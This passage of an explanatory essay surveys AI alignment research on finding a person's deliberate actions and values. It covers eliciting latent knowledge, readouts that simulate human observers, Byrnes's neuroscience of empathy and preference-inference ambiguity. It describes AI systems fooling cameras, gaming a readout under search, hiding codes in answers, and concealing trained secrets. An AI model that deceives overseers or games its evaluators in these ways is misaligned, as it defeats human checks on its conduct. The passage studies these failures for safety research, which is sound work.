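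One family of methods tries to get better labels. Someone who operates the vault and deliberately tampers with the camera knows more about the trick than an observer does. In the kitchen example, the cook who faked the slip could label the clip. Training would then penalise a readout that simulated an ordinary observer, because it would get this label wrong.

The breaker replies that the readout could simulate a much more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a readout would match the operator's labels but miss any trick that relied on physics no human understands. This counterexample is less of a problem for the kitchen robot, because a cook's deliberate actions come from plans that a person can think of. A thorough enough simulated observer who had seen the practice session could therefore recognise them. But the cook may still lie or misremember, and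 the robot might influence the cook in ways that neither of them understands.

AI assistants could also teach the labellers more about the world before they label anything. Christiano and colleagues answer that teaching people everything the AI has learned might take far more computation than training the AI did. People could instead adopt the AI's own network, but it might contain no variable for "diamond", in which case they would still need to find a translation.

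Another family of methods keeps the labels the same and changes which readouts training tends to produce. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them by the counterexamples they face. The center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 altogether. Prizes went to proposals that survived the known counterexamples, although the center then described new ones. The first four rows below come from Christiano and colleagues, and the last two come from the prize entries.

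| Training prefers readouts that | Why this might help | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Are simple | A translator needn't contain a full model of human judgement | Translating from a very large network may be more complicated than modelling a person |
| Need little computation | A translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap enough |
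| Use early steps of the AI's calculation | The AI works out the theft before the final video | The AI may know what people will believe before it knows what will happen |
| Work with few other AI models | A translator depends on the details of one model | A simulator can check which model it is attached to and give nonsense for any other |
| Change their answers little when the AI's state changes little | A simulator may suddenly switch answers when a trick becomes too fast to see | A small change inside the AI, like adding "not" to a sentence, can mean a large change in the world |
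| Give answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | A readout can hide a code in answers that people can't check |

The clearest example of the third row is a cautious thief, who tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, the AI can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A readout trained to produce its output as early as possible will output "safe". The resentful cook could cause the same mistake by planning to tip the salt only if everyone would take it for a slip.

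*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from evaluators with better or worse information, with the quality marked, and then asks the model for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. For the kitchen robot, the designers could mix labels from people who saw one camera angle, people who saw the whole week's footage, and the cook. This would teach the model how judgements change as information improves. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the designers would rely on the model to continue the trend correctly.

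### What happens in experiments

Experiments suggest that readouts often do better than the worst case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, when an addition problem came with the name "Bob", the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained readouts on the models' internal states for "Alice" prompts and tested them on "Bob" prompts.

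The readouts mostly still tracked the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a readout trained on Bob's errors and one trained on Alice's correct answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. Its score was then about 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the readout that followed Bob and 0.87 for the one that followed Alice. Two methods for finding truth without labels recovered only 15% and 36% in a similar test.

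This is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer it doesn't give, but weaker evidence that the readout isn't a human simulator. People could work out the correct answers, so a readout that simulated a careful person would also have scored well. Mallen and colleagues also changed the models as little as possible when teaching them Bob's errors, which may have left the original knowledge unusually easy to find.

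*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that need no labels, and methods that learn from labels on easier tasks, in cases where something else stands out more than truth. In one test, a language model had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers had added something irrelevant to one of the solutions, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Most methods picked out the most prominent feature, such as a statement's political leaning, instead of the one the prompt asked about.

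They also varied the mix of training examples, because real failures are often rare. In one set of computer commands, 99% were safe, and in another, all were safe. In a third challenge, they mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. None of the methods performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining them helped only partly.

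All three difficulties would arise in the kitchen. A face or a moving hand may stand out more in the robot's model than deliberateness does. Nearly everything a cook does is deliberate, so an unfiltered set of clips would contain few accidents. Some clips, such as those of a cook salting every pot from habit, can't be clearly labelled as deliberate or not. Labels from real kitchens would help with the first two difficulties if the designers included enough accidents and misleading scenes.

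### Models that learned from human language

So far we've assumed that the world model has no connection to human words. But many current models learn from text, or from pictures paired with text, which ties many of their concepts to words. The designers could ask such a model, "Did the cook mean to knock the spoon off?"

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) strongly supports this reply. Its method has a language model label examples so that the labels are consistent and help predict one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for school maths problems and for questions that test truthfulness. For judging which answers are more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on crowdsourced human labels. The concepts were evidently in the model already. Canavan and colleagues' results qualify this, since consistent labels can track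 the wrong feature.

Recognising intentions in video is harder. *AccidentBench* (2025) includes questions about intent in scenes with vehicles and vessels. On the hard ones, GPT-5 scored 69% for river scenes but only 22% for ocean scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46% and 20%. The river scores are all multiples of 1/26, so they probably come from just 26 questions, and a few lucky answers would change them noticeably. Even so, an average over both settings would not show how much GPT-5's accuracy varied between them.

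*iSafetyBench* (2025) tested eight vision-language models on clips of normal work and accidents in industrial settings, and most scored between 35% and 50%. The models had to name the actions or hazards in each clip, which they could do from visible results such as a falling load, without working out what anyone intended. Newer models may do much better. A more useful test for a value learner would use pairs of clips with nearly identical movements, one deliberate and one accidental, and ask the people in them which was which.

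The model's answer may also differ from what it represents internally. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reply as though it knew that the user was female, but to deny knowing this when asked. Of the methods they compared for discovering the secret, the most effective involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue, which often made it reveal what it had denied.

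Readouts could avoid this by using internal states instead of answers, as the readout on Assran and colleagues' video model did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes LatentQA and Activation Oracles, two methods that train a separate decoder to interpret a language model's internal states, and proposes training a second personality within the model to report information the model contains. With any of these methods, the designers could ask about the cook's intention in ordinary English. But the decoder or second personality also learns from examples, so it could still report what a person would say about the cook.

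### When a system searches for a high score

A readout that answers questions correctly on ordinary clips may still fail to identify deliberate actions once a system chooses its own actions by the readout's score. Suppose the robot gets credit when the cook deliberately chooses the dinner the robot has made, and the readout wrongly reports a deliberate choice in one of every 1,000 plans the robot might consider. If we checked the readout on a random plan, we'd probably find no error.

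Suppose the robot considers 10,000 plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score. About ten plans will contain the error, and the chance that at least one does is about 99.995%. If mistaken scores can be higher than genuine ones, the robot will almost always choose a mistake. It might put the plate where the cook's hand will land on it, or describe the dinner so confusingly that the cook says yes to something else.

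The AI in the vault does the same thing when it selects a plan that fools the camera. A human simulator is especially dangerous here because the AI's search will favour anything that people would mistake for a good result. Asking a language model doesn't remove the problem, because the robot can search for scenes that make the language model output yes. Mallen et al. and Canavan et al. tested their methods on fixed sets of examples, so their results don't show how well the methods stay accurate under this kind of search.

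The designers could reduce the pressure by using the readout only on footage recorded before the robot started acting. The robot then couldn't steer the cook's behavior to fool the readout. The readout's systematic errors would still distort what the robot learned about the cook's values, but the robot wouldn't be seeking them out. It also couldn't learn from the cook's reactions to its help, which might be some of the most useful evidence.

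### Reading the whole model

The designers might try to understand the entire world model instead of training a readout for one concept. They could then locate "deliberate action" directly and check how it connects to the cook's beliefs and wishes. They might even build a new system whose goals refer to the concepts they found.

The case for this approach relies partly on the idea that capable learners converge on similar concepts, and partly on how an advanced system would use its world model. Planning a dinner may require facts about lentils, the cook's mood and the shop's opening hours, so the planner needs all of them in some common format. If the designers worked out that format, they could decode many concepts at once.

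Existing models don't fit this picture very well. Researchers used a technique called ROME to edit a language model so that it associated the Eiffel Tower with Rome instead of Paris. The model then wrote about the tower as though it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. If a robot stored its knowledge of deliberate actions in separate pieces like this, finding one piece would give the designers an incomplete pointer. More advanced models might be better integrated.

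*Research Agenda*, a 2025 post on "standalone world-models", proposes producing a model that people can read from the start, rather than deciphering a neural network. A learning process would search for the shortest description of a large and varied set of data, measuring length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. The expected result is a hierarchy of definitions in which each step is simple given the earlier ones, so a reader could trace an unfamiliar term back to familiar ones.

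The post suggests that human world models show this is possible, because people understand complicated things by breaking them into manageable parts. That is some evidence, but people can use a concept without being able to write it down. Philosophers, for example, easily recognise deliberate actions but don't agree on how to define them. The post acknowledges that parts of our own world models may be accessible only to intuition, but predicts that the world model it proposes will be fully understandable.

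The shortest description may also be very hard to find. According to the post, using a readable language should add a fixed amount of computation, because any general programming language can interpret any other. This argument limits how much longer the description gets, but not how long it takes to find a good one. Of the task's three parts, the post describes the theory for learning abstractions as well developed, recognising them when they reappear in a different form as not yet formalised, and sorting raw data into suitable sets as almost untouched. Its optimistic estimate of three to five years therefore seems too confident.

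Byrnes raised the more basic objection that a learned model may be too large to read. He imagined one with 10 million unlabelled variables and a billion connections, such as "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". This connection might roughly mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know. At one second per connection, reading the list once would take about 32 years.

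The model would be out of date by the time people had studied it. Byrnes thinks people have five thoughts a second, and a robot that edited its model that often would make 432,000 edits a day. Designers who paused it to study each change would lose to a competitor who didn't. The person he was talking to replied that a world model should at least be easier to understand than one mixed up with a system's goals, and that designers could simulate a plan to see whether it ended badly. Byrnes asked how anybody would recognise a bad ending in a list of numbered variables.

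His objection is strong against reading the whole model by hand, but a value learner needs only the part that describes what people do and why, not the part that describes hubcaps. The designers can start looking for that part with labelled clips. They would have to recheck the readout as the model changed, but that is much less work than rereading a billion connections. They might eventually use automated tools to read the rest of the model, though they would then need a reason to trust the tools' descriptions.

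### Byrnes's "1st-person problem"

Suppose the robot can reliably tell what people do deliberately. Byrnes pointed out that labels on other people's conduct still don't determine how an AI itself behaves. We can easily find a video in which Alice deceives Bob and label it "deception", but we want the AI to treat "I am deceiving Bob" as bad. Byrnes called this the "1st-person problem".

One reader thought an AI might solve this by noticing that it resembles Alice, and inferring that if deception is bad when Alice does it, its own deception should be bad too. Byrnes replied that an AI can consistently think that Alice shouldn't deceive Bob but that it should. He can understand why a spider wants to eat flies, and even think it good for spiders to eat them, without wanting to eat flies himself. The designers need to change what the AI wants, but understanding another agent's position changes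 only what it believes.

The designers could instead label the AI's own behaviour, but they could mark a deception as bad only after catching it, and a capable AI might do a lot of harm before then.

They also don't want the AI to apply every rule equally to itself and others. For example, Byrnes would like it never to deceive people, but doesn't want it to intervene whenever one bystander deceives another.

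Third-person labels are the right kind for finding a person's actions, since the cook is somebody else. They are harder to use if the designers want the same concept to restrain the robot. Suppose they have a readout for "the cook deliberately ruins a recipe card" and want to stop the robot from ruining one too. They know exactly where the robot's motor commands are, but not which commands would count as the same act. A readout trained on human arms might not respond to the robot's metal one. Nikulin and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem when they tried to transfer codes from some simulated bodies to another.

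Another reader suggested looking for the AI's concept of itself, since researchers had already found and altered other concepts inside language models. If the designers could replace "Alice" with "I" in the AI's representation of Alice deceiving Bob, they might turn a third-person example into a first-person one. This would work only if the AI represented its own actions and people's actions in a similar form, and there is no obvious reason it would if it receives its own motor commands directly.

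## How human brains may pick out other people's actions and feelings

People can already pick out another person's deliberate actions, which is what the robot's designers want the robot to do. Someone watching a stranger make dinner can usually see what she is trying to do, and can tell whether she tossed a spoon or dropped it. The observer's brain does this even though nobody labelled the patterns in it. So the problem has at least one solution, and the designers might be able to copy it.

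How much this argument from existence helps depends on how people recognize each other's actions and feelings. If evolution built a detailed model of agents into the brain, the human case shows only that a system with such a model can solve the problem. In a reply to Byrnes, Kosoy raised another doubt, that humans watching humans is an easier case than an AI watching humans. A human observer has hands like the cook's and has been hungry, unlike the robot, which has a metal arm and no appetite. The observer has probably also boiled something before.

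Byrnes thinks the relevant part of the human brain learns from scratch. He has puzzled since 2019 over how such a brain could have social instincts, and taught himself neuroscience largely to find out. He gave an early account in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). His current theory is in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he last revised in May 2026.

### A learned cortex and innate circuits

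Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out roughly random and builds the world model. The "Steering Subsystem" consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genes specify. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding and slowing growth. Byrnes thinks similar groups produce social reactions such as the wish to be liked.

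Suppose a housemate tastes the cook's lentils and calls them "interesting". The cook takes this as an insult, and it hurts. Her understanding of the remark is a pattern in her cortex, which has to trigger an innate reaction. Her genes can't specify a connection between that pattern and the reaction, because the pattern didn't exist when she was born. Learning could make the connection, but only with a signal that indicates when the reaction is appropriate. The robot's designers have the same problem, since the learned model is unlabelled in both cases.

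There is reasonable support for giving the older brain structures a large role. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, as a separate and mostly innate visual system that serves the Steering Subsystem. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that many ancient brainstem circuits remain essential and that the cortex influences behaviour through them. Neither point establishes that these circuits detect people or produce compassion.

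Whether the cortex learns from scratch is more controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who agree with him that it does. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Their side holds that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised knowledge, which could include knowledge of agents and goals. Byrnes calls his summary of the camps a caricature, so it's a poor guide to the strength of his opponents' arguments.

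### Geese, strangers and crude detectors

Byrnes's simplest example is a gosling, which fixes on a conspicuous object between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes.

He suggests that an innate circuit detects anything roughly mother-like. During those few hours, each detection trains a predictor, a small learning system that takes the gosling's detailed visual patterns as input and learns what this particular mother looks like. Then its training stops, and its output goes to the innate circuits that make the gosling follow her.

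The crude detector supplies a grounding signal, and the trained predictor is a pointer to the mother. The genes only have to specify where the predictor's output goes, not which patterns in the gosling's brain will represent her. But the predictor also learns the detector's mistakes, as when goslings follow boots.

Byrnes's second example is a small child who is afraid of unfamiliar adults. An innate circuit detects an adult nearby and produces fear, unless a predictor is already signalling safety. At the first meeting the predictor makes no particular prediction, so the child is frightened and the predictor learns to predict fear. If the stranger stays, is kind and brings out a toy, the child eventually relaxes. The predictor then learns to predict safety around this person, and the next meeting goes better. The innate circuit has therefore helped to produce a reaction to a particular adult,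 even though it can't tell one adult from another.

He offers both examples as practice in thinking about such circuits. He hasn't read the research on imprinting in depth, and he isn't confident that human fear of strangers works this way.

The current theory applies the same arrangement to people in general. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species, because nearly all behave differently towards their own kind, as in mating, fighting and parenting. In humans, these detectors might respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. A predictor trained on their signals can respond when someone merely thinks about a person, just as people can feel nervous when told there is a spider behind them.

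### An echo of somebody else's punch

Working out how someone feels takes more than detecting that they are there, and Byrnes's 2022 account relies on overlap between concepts to explain it. Suppose a predictor in a person's brain has learned to produce a cringe when somebody punches that person in the stomach. The patterns for "I get punched in the stomach" and "he gets punched in the stomach" differ but share some parts, so the predictor should respond weakly when the person sees someone else take the punch.

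A toy predictor with invented numbers shows the effect. It predicts a cringe by adding a weight for "a punch in the stomach" to a weight for whose stomach it is. After its owner has been punched several times, it has learned a weight of 0.5 for the punch and 0.5 for "me", so it predicts a full cringe of 1. The weight for "him" is still 0, so it predicts a cringe of 0.5 when he gets punched.

Byrnes calls this weaker response a "transient empathetic simulation". It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second, and needn't lead to kindness. If a rival's pain triggers the simulation, an innate circuit could respond with pleasure. An angry person can become angrier on noticing that the other person is calm. In his account, ordinary empathy occurs when the simulation is strong and lasts long enough for the observer to share the feeling.

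### Why learning doesn't erase the echo

Beren Millidge argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that brains develop empathy by default. A brain can't experience the reward of every situation, so it has to learn a model that predicts rewards in new situations. If the brain represents "I am comfortable" and "he is comfortable" in similar ways, the model will tend to assign some reward to both.

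Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that this effect would disappear almost at once. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may feel hopeful on first seeing feta, but one bite is enough to form a separate opinion of feta. Similarly, a person tastes tofu when eating it but not when watching Ahmed eat it. The brain therefore gets plenty of evidence that the two situations have different rewards, and the world model already has to distinguish them to predict what happens next.

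The toy predictor has the same weakness. Each time its owner sees somebody else get punched and feels no punch, the prediction of 0.5 was too high. Suppose the predictor lowers both of the weights it used by a tenth of its prediction, which reduces the next prediction by a fifth. After ten such sightings, the echo has shrunk to

$$0.5\times0.8^{10}\approx0.05$$

Further punches to the owner wouldn't preserve the echo for long, because the predictor can fit both cases by giving more weight to "me" and a negative weight to "him".

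Byrnes's solution is to stop the predictor learning while a person attends to somebody else. The predictor still produces an output then, but its weights don't change, so the echo stays at 0.5. This is a small addition to the brain, and evolution could plausibly have produced it. It also means Byrnes and Millidge disagree less about the overlap than about whether it needs protection.

Everyday evidence doesn't settle the matter. Adults still cringe when they see a punch, which fits Byrnes's theory. But in a comment on Millidge's post, Byrnes acknowledged that someone who saw punches every day might stop cringing. This could mean that the predictor had unlearned the response, or that the person had learned to direct their attention elsewhere. An experiment would have to measure attention to tell these explanations apart.

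In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), Cecilia Heyes gives learning a larger role, arguing that the automatic part of empathy is built by associative learning, which links things that occur together. Such links can form when a distressed baby hears itself cry, which Heyes calls "self-stimulation", or when an adult mirrors the baby's emotion. Heyes also expects new experiences to strengthen empathy and social change to damage it. Byrnes agrees that people learn which expressions go with which feelings, so the two differ mainly on whether an innate mechanism protects and uses what people learn.

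### The 2026 version

The current theory replaces the cringe predictor with one that Byrnes calls an "interoceptive concept finder". Interoception is the sense of one's own body, including pain, warmth and a racing heart. This predictor's only inputs are learned concepts about such feelings. In Byrnes's account, roughly the following happens when an observer sees the cook taste her lentils and smile.

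1. On earlier occasions, the observer felt pleasure and paid attention to it. The predictor learned that a certain learned concept goes with the innate signal for pleasure.
2. The observer also learned that pleasure goes with smiling.
3. The cook now triggers an innate detector of people. This sets off a "social attention reflex", which directs the observer's attention to her and briefly away from the observer's own body.
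4. The concept of pleasure no longer has to match what the observer feels, so the cook's smile can activate it. The predictor responds, and a gate that opens only during the reflex passes its output on to circuits that treat it as the cook's feeling.

The predictor learns only in conditions like those of the first step, when the observer is attending to their own body. Byrnes compares this readout to the linear probes researchers train on neural networks. Its labels come from the observer's own feelings, and the brain then applies it to someone else's feelings.

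The November 2025 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* already contained some of this. It used the example of a bullying boss called Zoe to explain why a brain might need two predictors of stress. One learns that meeting Zoe is stressful and prepares the employee for it. The other takes concepts of feelings as input and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. That version also described a "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Byrnes renamed the flag the social attention reflex in April 2026 because he had come to think of it as a fast reaction, like being startled. In May he rewrote the explanation of the predictor and removed a daydreaming example that he now considered partly wrong.

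The change since 2022 is larger. The earlier account included the overlap between two events, but mentioned only in a footnote that the brain would have to recognise an echo and protect it from learning. The newer account explains how attention could do both.

Byrnes is sure of the general problem, the innate detectors and the predictors, and feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and the gate. The specific instincts he builds from these parts are more speculative, and he expects them to be oversimplified at best. His main example is a circuit that makes another person's apparent pleasure rewarding to an observer who sees them as a friend, and unpleasant to one who sees them as an enemy. This circuit could produce compassion and spite, and could also make people want admiration, because it would often be active when somebody has just turned to look at them and is probably thinking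 about them.

Rats sometimes choose to help other rats, and in one experiment they freed only the trapped rats they were friendly towards. This is consistent with the circuit, but Byrnes points out a simpler explanation. A happy rat might make a certain squeak, which other rats might find rewarding without feeling any echo of its happiness.

A reader suggested a similar shortcut for people, in which innate detectors recognise facial expressions directly. Byrnes doubts that this is the main mechanism because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good argument against relying on faces alone, but innate detectors could also respond to tone of voice.

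### Whose feeling is it?

The gate is supposed to keep the observer from confusing the cook's feelings with their own, but it depends on timing. If the observer burns a finger just as the cook smiles, and the burn still holds some of the observer's attention, the gate could let the observer's pain through as if it were the cook's. Byrnes thinks attention shifts about ten times a second, so such mistakes might be brief. The theory would gain support if experiments showed that people judge others' feelings to be closer to their own than they are, and do so most when something draws attention to their own bodies.

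Another reader questioned whether attention is selective enough for these circuits to learn the right thing. For example, a person might become afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on one in a dark basement. Byrnes accepted that this would happen, slightly. The predictor would treat the bike, the basement and the lighting as weak evidence of danger, and later encounters with harmless bikes would remove the effect. This answer is reasonable when later experience can correct the mistake, but it is less reassuring for the echo, because the predictor stops learning whenever the person attends to other people.

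Byrnes suggests finding the circuit in a real brain by locating an innate detector, such as one for faces, and then studying each group of cells it sends signals to. He doesn't know exactly where the reflex is, but he guesses it is somewhere in the hypothalamus, which is small, deep and hard to study.

### When the learned concepts change

A pointer into a learned model can fail if the model keeps changing. The gosling's predictor is especially vulnerable because its training stops within a day of hatching. If the patterns that represent the gosling's mother later shift, the predictor could stop recognising her.

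A reader raised this problem and suggested that the predictor should keep learning. Byrnes considered having the predictor train itself to be 100% confident that it sees the mother whenever it is more than 95% confident. This might help it keep recognizing her as the patterns shift. But without an independent check, it might also become more and more confident about noise. He thought the patterns in a brain might not change enough to matter. Adults can recall events from decades ago, which suggests that many learned concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood.

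The 2026 predictor of feelings is in a better position because it keeps getting correct labels as its owner has feelings and attends to them. If the concept of pleasure gradually changes, the predictor can follow it. But these labels cover only the owner's pleasure. If the model represented other people's pleasure with entirely separate patterns, the predictor would miss it, even while working perfectly on its owner.

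This is a greater risk for an AI that learns much faster than a person. Such a system might benefit from replacing a shared concept of pleasure with a detailed theory of human brain chemistry and a separate record of its own internal states. The designers would have to check that the overlap remained.

### What infants see in an action

Byrnes's theory is mostly about feelings, and it assumes that the brain works out what people are doing through general learning. Researchers can test this assumption in infants, because they have had little time to learn.

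Francesca Simion, Lucia Regolin and Hermann Bulf (2008) showed moving dots to two-day-old babies. The babies looked longer at dots that traced the movements of a walking hen than at dots that moved randomly. The babies had presumably never seen a hen, so the preference is unlikely to come from experience. This is good evidence for a crude innate detector of the kind Byrnes needs, but it doesn't show which part of the brain contains it.

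Amanda Woodward (1998) studied whether infants notice what a person is reaching for. Nine-month-olds watched an arm reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the arm reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the original toy, as though the choice of toy mattered more to them than the path. They didn't show this pattern when a rod touched the toy instead. Five-month-olds gave similar but weaker results.

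György Gergely and colleagues (1995) tested whether one-year-olds expect efficient action. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Infants who had seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference. This resembles the tests of agency that measure whether behaviour responds to changed consequences.

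By nine or twelve months, infants have watched people for thousands of hours, so neither result shows that knowledge of goals is innate. Younger infants provide a better test, but their results are mixed. Jessica Sommerville and colleagues (2005) gave three-month-olds, who couldn't yet grasp objects, mittens that stuck to toys so they could pick them up. Infants who used the mittens first were then sensitive to another person's goal, while those who hadn't used them weren't. This suggests that infants learn about other people's actions from their own. However, Shari Liu and colleagues (2019) found that three-month-olds with no such practice looked longer at an inefficient reach, provided that the reach visibly changed an object. This finding is easier to explain if some expectations about agents develop without practice.

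Replications give reasons for caution. Looking time is only an indirect sign of what an infant expects. Maria Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) measured where infants looked before a reach finished, and found that they anticipated the old path rather than the old goal. A later project in 37 laboratories did not replicate a well-known finding that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. About half the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. This failure doesn't refute Woodward or Gergely, because it concerns which character infants like, but it weakens the case for a rich set of innate social judgements.

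The evidence for innate detectors is stronger than the evidence about what the cortex contains at birth. The newborns' preference can be explained by a circuit in the brainstem, as Byrnes would argue, or by one in the cortex, as his opponents would, and looking times alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Does the theory locate actions or only feelings?

Byrnes says that his mechanism covers only feelings. Someone wondering whether Zoe can see the moon from where she is standing may imagine her view, but no innate circuit can respond to what they imagine. The general reason he gives is that the Steering Subsystem has its own signals for pain, warmth and arousal, which a predictor can learn to match, but no signal for "saxophone" that could be connected with the thought that Zoe is looking at one.

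It has no signal for "she is deliberately soaking the lentils" either. The theory therefore doesn't supply $g$, the designers' missing pointer to the cook's actions, though it offers a way to detect that a person is present and to tell roughly how she feels.

Visible feelings are useful to a value learner. If the cook looks annoyed when the spoon falls and pleased when the lentils turn out soft, the robot has evidence about what she wants without a list of her actions. Her annoyance could also be a clue that the spoon fell by accident. But many deliberate actions come with no visible feeling, and feelings can be faked. A cook who leaves lentils to soak overnight may be asleep for most of that time, and a resentful cook who tips salt into somebody's soup may pretend to be upset so that it looks like an accident.

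The same method might still work for actions if the designers supplied the missing signal. The robot's software could record which movements the robot planned and which resulted from a fault or a push. The designers could train a readout on these examples, then apply it, without further training, while the robot watches the cook. Byrnes observes that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" share the concept of juggling. If the robot's model also had a shared concept of acting on purpose, the readout might detect it in both the robot's actions and the cook's.

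Infants in sticky mittens may be doing something similar. But Nikulin and colleagues had trouble transferring action labels between simulated bodies, which is discouraging. People have a large advantage here because the cook's arm is so much like their own, and this is probably the best reason to accept Kosoy's reply.

### Building it into an AI

The kitchen robot would need feelings, or something that plays the same role, for a readout of feelings to work. It could have signals for a low battery or an overheating motor, but these don't correspond closely to hunger and pain. It doesn't smile when its battery is full, so it couldn't learn from its own case that smiles go with pleasure. It might learn this from human language, but then much of the link between itself and the cook would come from people's descriptions.

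Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, an AI company, have tested a simpler idea called self-other overlap. *Against empathy-by-default* names Carauleanu, along with Millidge, as expecting empathy to follow from similar representations. The researchers gave language models pairs of matched prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and trained them to have similar internal states for both. They then tested the models on a story in which a burglar wants to steal something valuable and the model can send him to the wrong room. In a small model, misleading answers fell from about 74% to 17%. In two larger models, they fell from 100% to below 10%, with little effect on general ability.

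These are large improvements, but the test favours the method. A model that treats a question about the burglar as a question about itself will name the room it would go to, which is also the honest answer, even if it has no concern for honesty or for the burglar. The results would be more convincing if the test used situations where the other person needs something different from what the model would choose for itself.

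Self-other overlap also removes the distinction between one's own feelings and other people's, which Byrnes's theory preserves. His gate marks an echo as somebody else's feeling, so the observer can respond to it differently. A robot that represented the cook's hunger exactly as it represented its own low battery might offer her a charger instead of food. To help her, it has to detect the need and attribute it to her. Continued training for accurate prediction would also tend to separate the two representations again, for the reason Byrnes gave about tofu and feta, unless the designers kept training for overlap as well.

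If designers copied Byrnes's circuit instead, they would have to choose which parts to include. The human version produces spite as well as compassion, and Byrnes suspects that a similar circuit makes people enjoy being feared. The designers could try to fix the "friend or enemy" setting at "friend". Byrnes doesn't necessarily want AI systems to seek status either. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he recommends research on both human social instincts and what reward functions an AI should have.

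Even a purely compassionate version has two weaknesses. The circuit responds to how the cook seems to feel, so a capable robot could score well by making her smile, whether or not she was happy. It could also avoid low scores by not looking at her. Some people similarly stop seeing a friend who is always miserable, and some who work with traumatised patients burn out and leave. Byrnes finds this avoidance less puzzling than the fact that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. Designers would need to know why people do so if they want the robot to stay in the kitchen when the cook is upset.

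## From a person's actions to what the person values

Suppose the designers have found $g$, so the robot has an accurate list of what the cook deliberately did and in which situations. The actions on that list still reflect both the cook's wishes and the cook's mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. This behaviour could mean that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or that the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

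### Three explanations of one cook

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that this ambiguity affects everything a person does. It divides a person into a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

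Suppose the cook soaks dry lentils, leaves soaked ones alone and salts every pot, even when the stock is already salty. All three of these pairs predict exactly that:

| Pair | Goal | Planner | How a robot with this goal would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Soft lentils and well-seasoned soup | Chooses well, but salts without tasting | Warn the cook about salty stock |
| Faultless | Doing exactly what the cook does in each situation | Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Change nothing, because the cook never makes a mistake |
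| Perverse | Hard lentils and badly seasoned soup | Picks the worst action for this goal, except with salty stock | Keep the lentils dry and ruin the soup |

The perverse pair consists of the sensible goal with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses it back. More footage wouldn't help the robot choose, because both pairs predict the same actions for every pot the cook will ever fill. The problem remains even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

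They also prove that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can output the same behaviour whatever the goal is. The cook could want nothing, or want all lentils destroyed, and still make dinner as usual.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the person's preferences unchanged, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove some other ambiguities. When the person's planning is unknown, the resulting ambiguity is not harmless, and watching more environments does not remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how bad this could be. The robot's regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some goal that fits the cook's behaviour.

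### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

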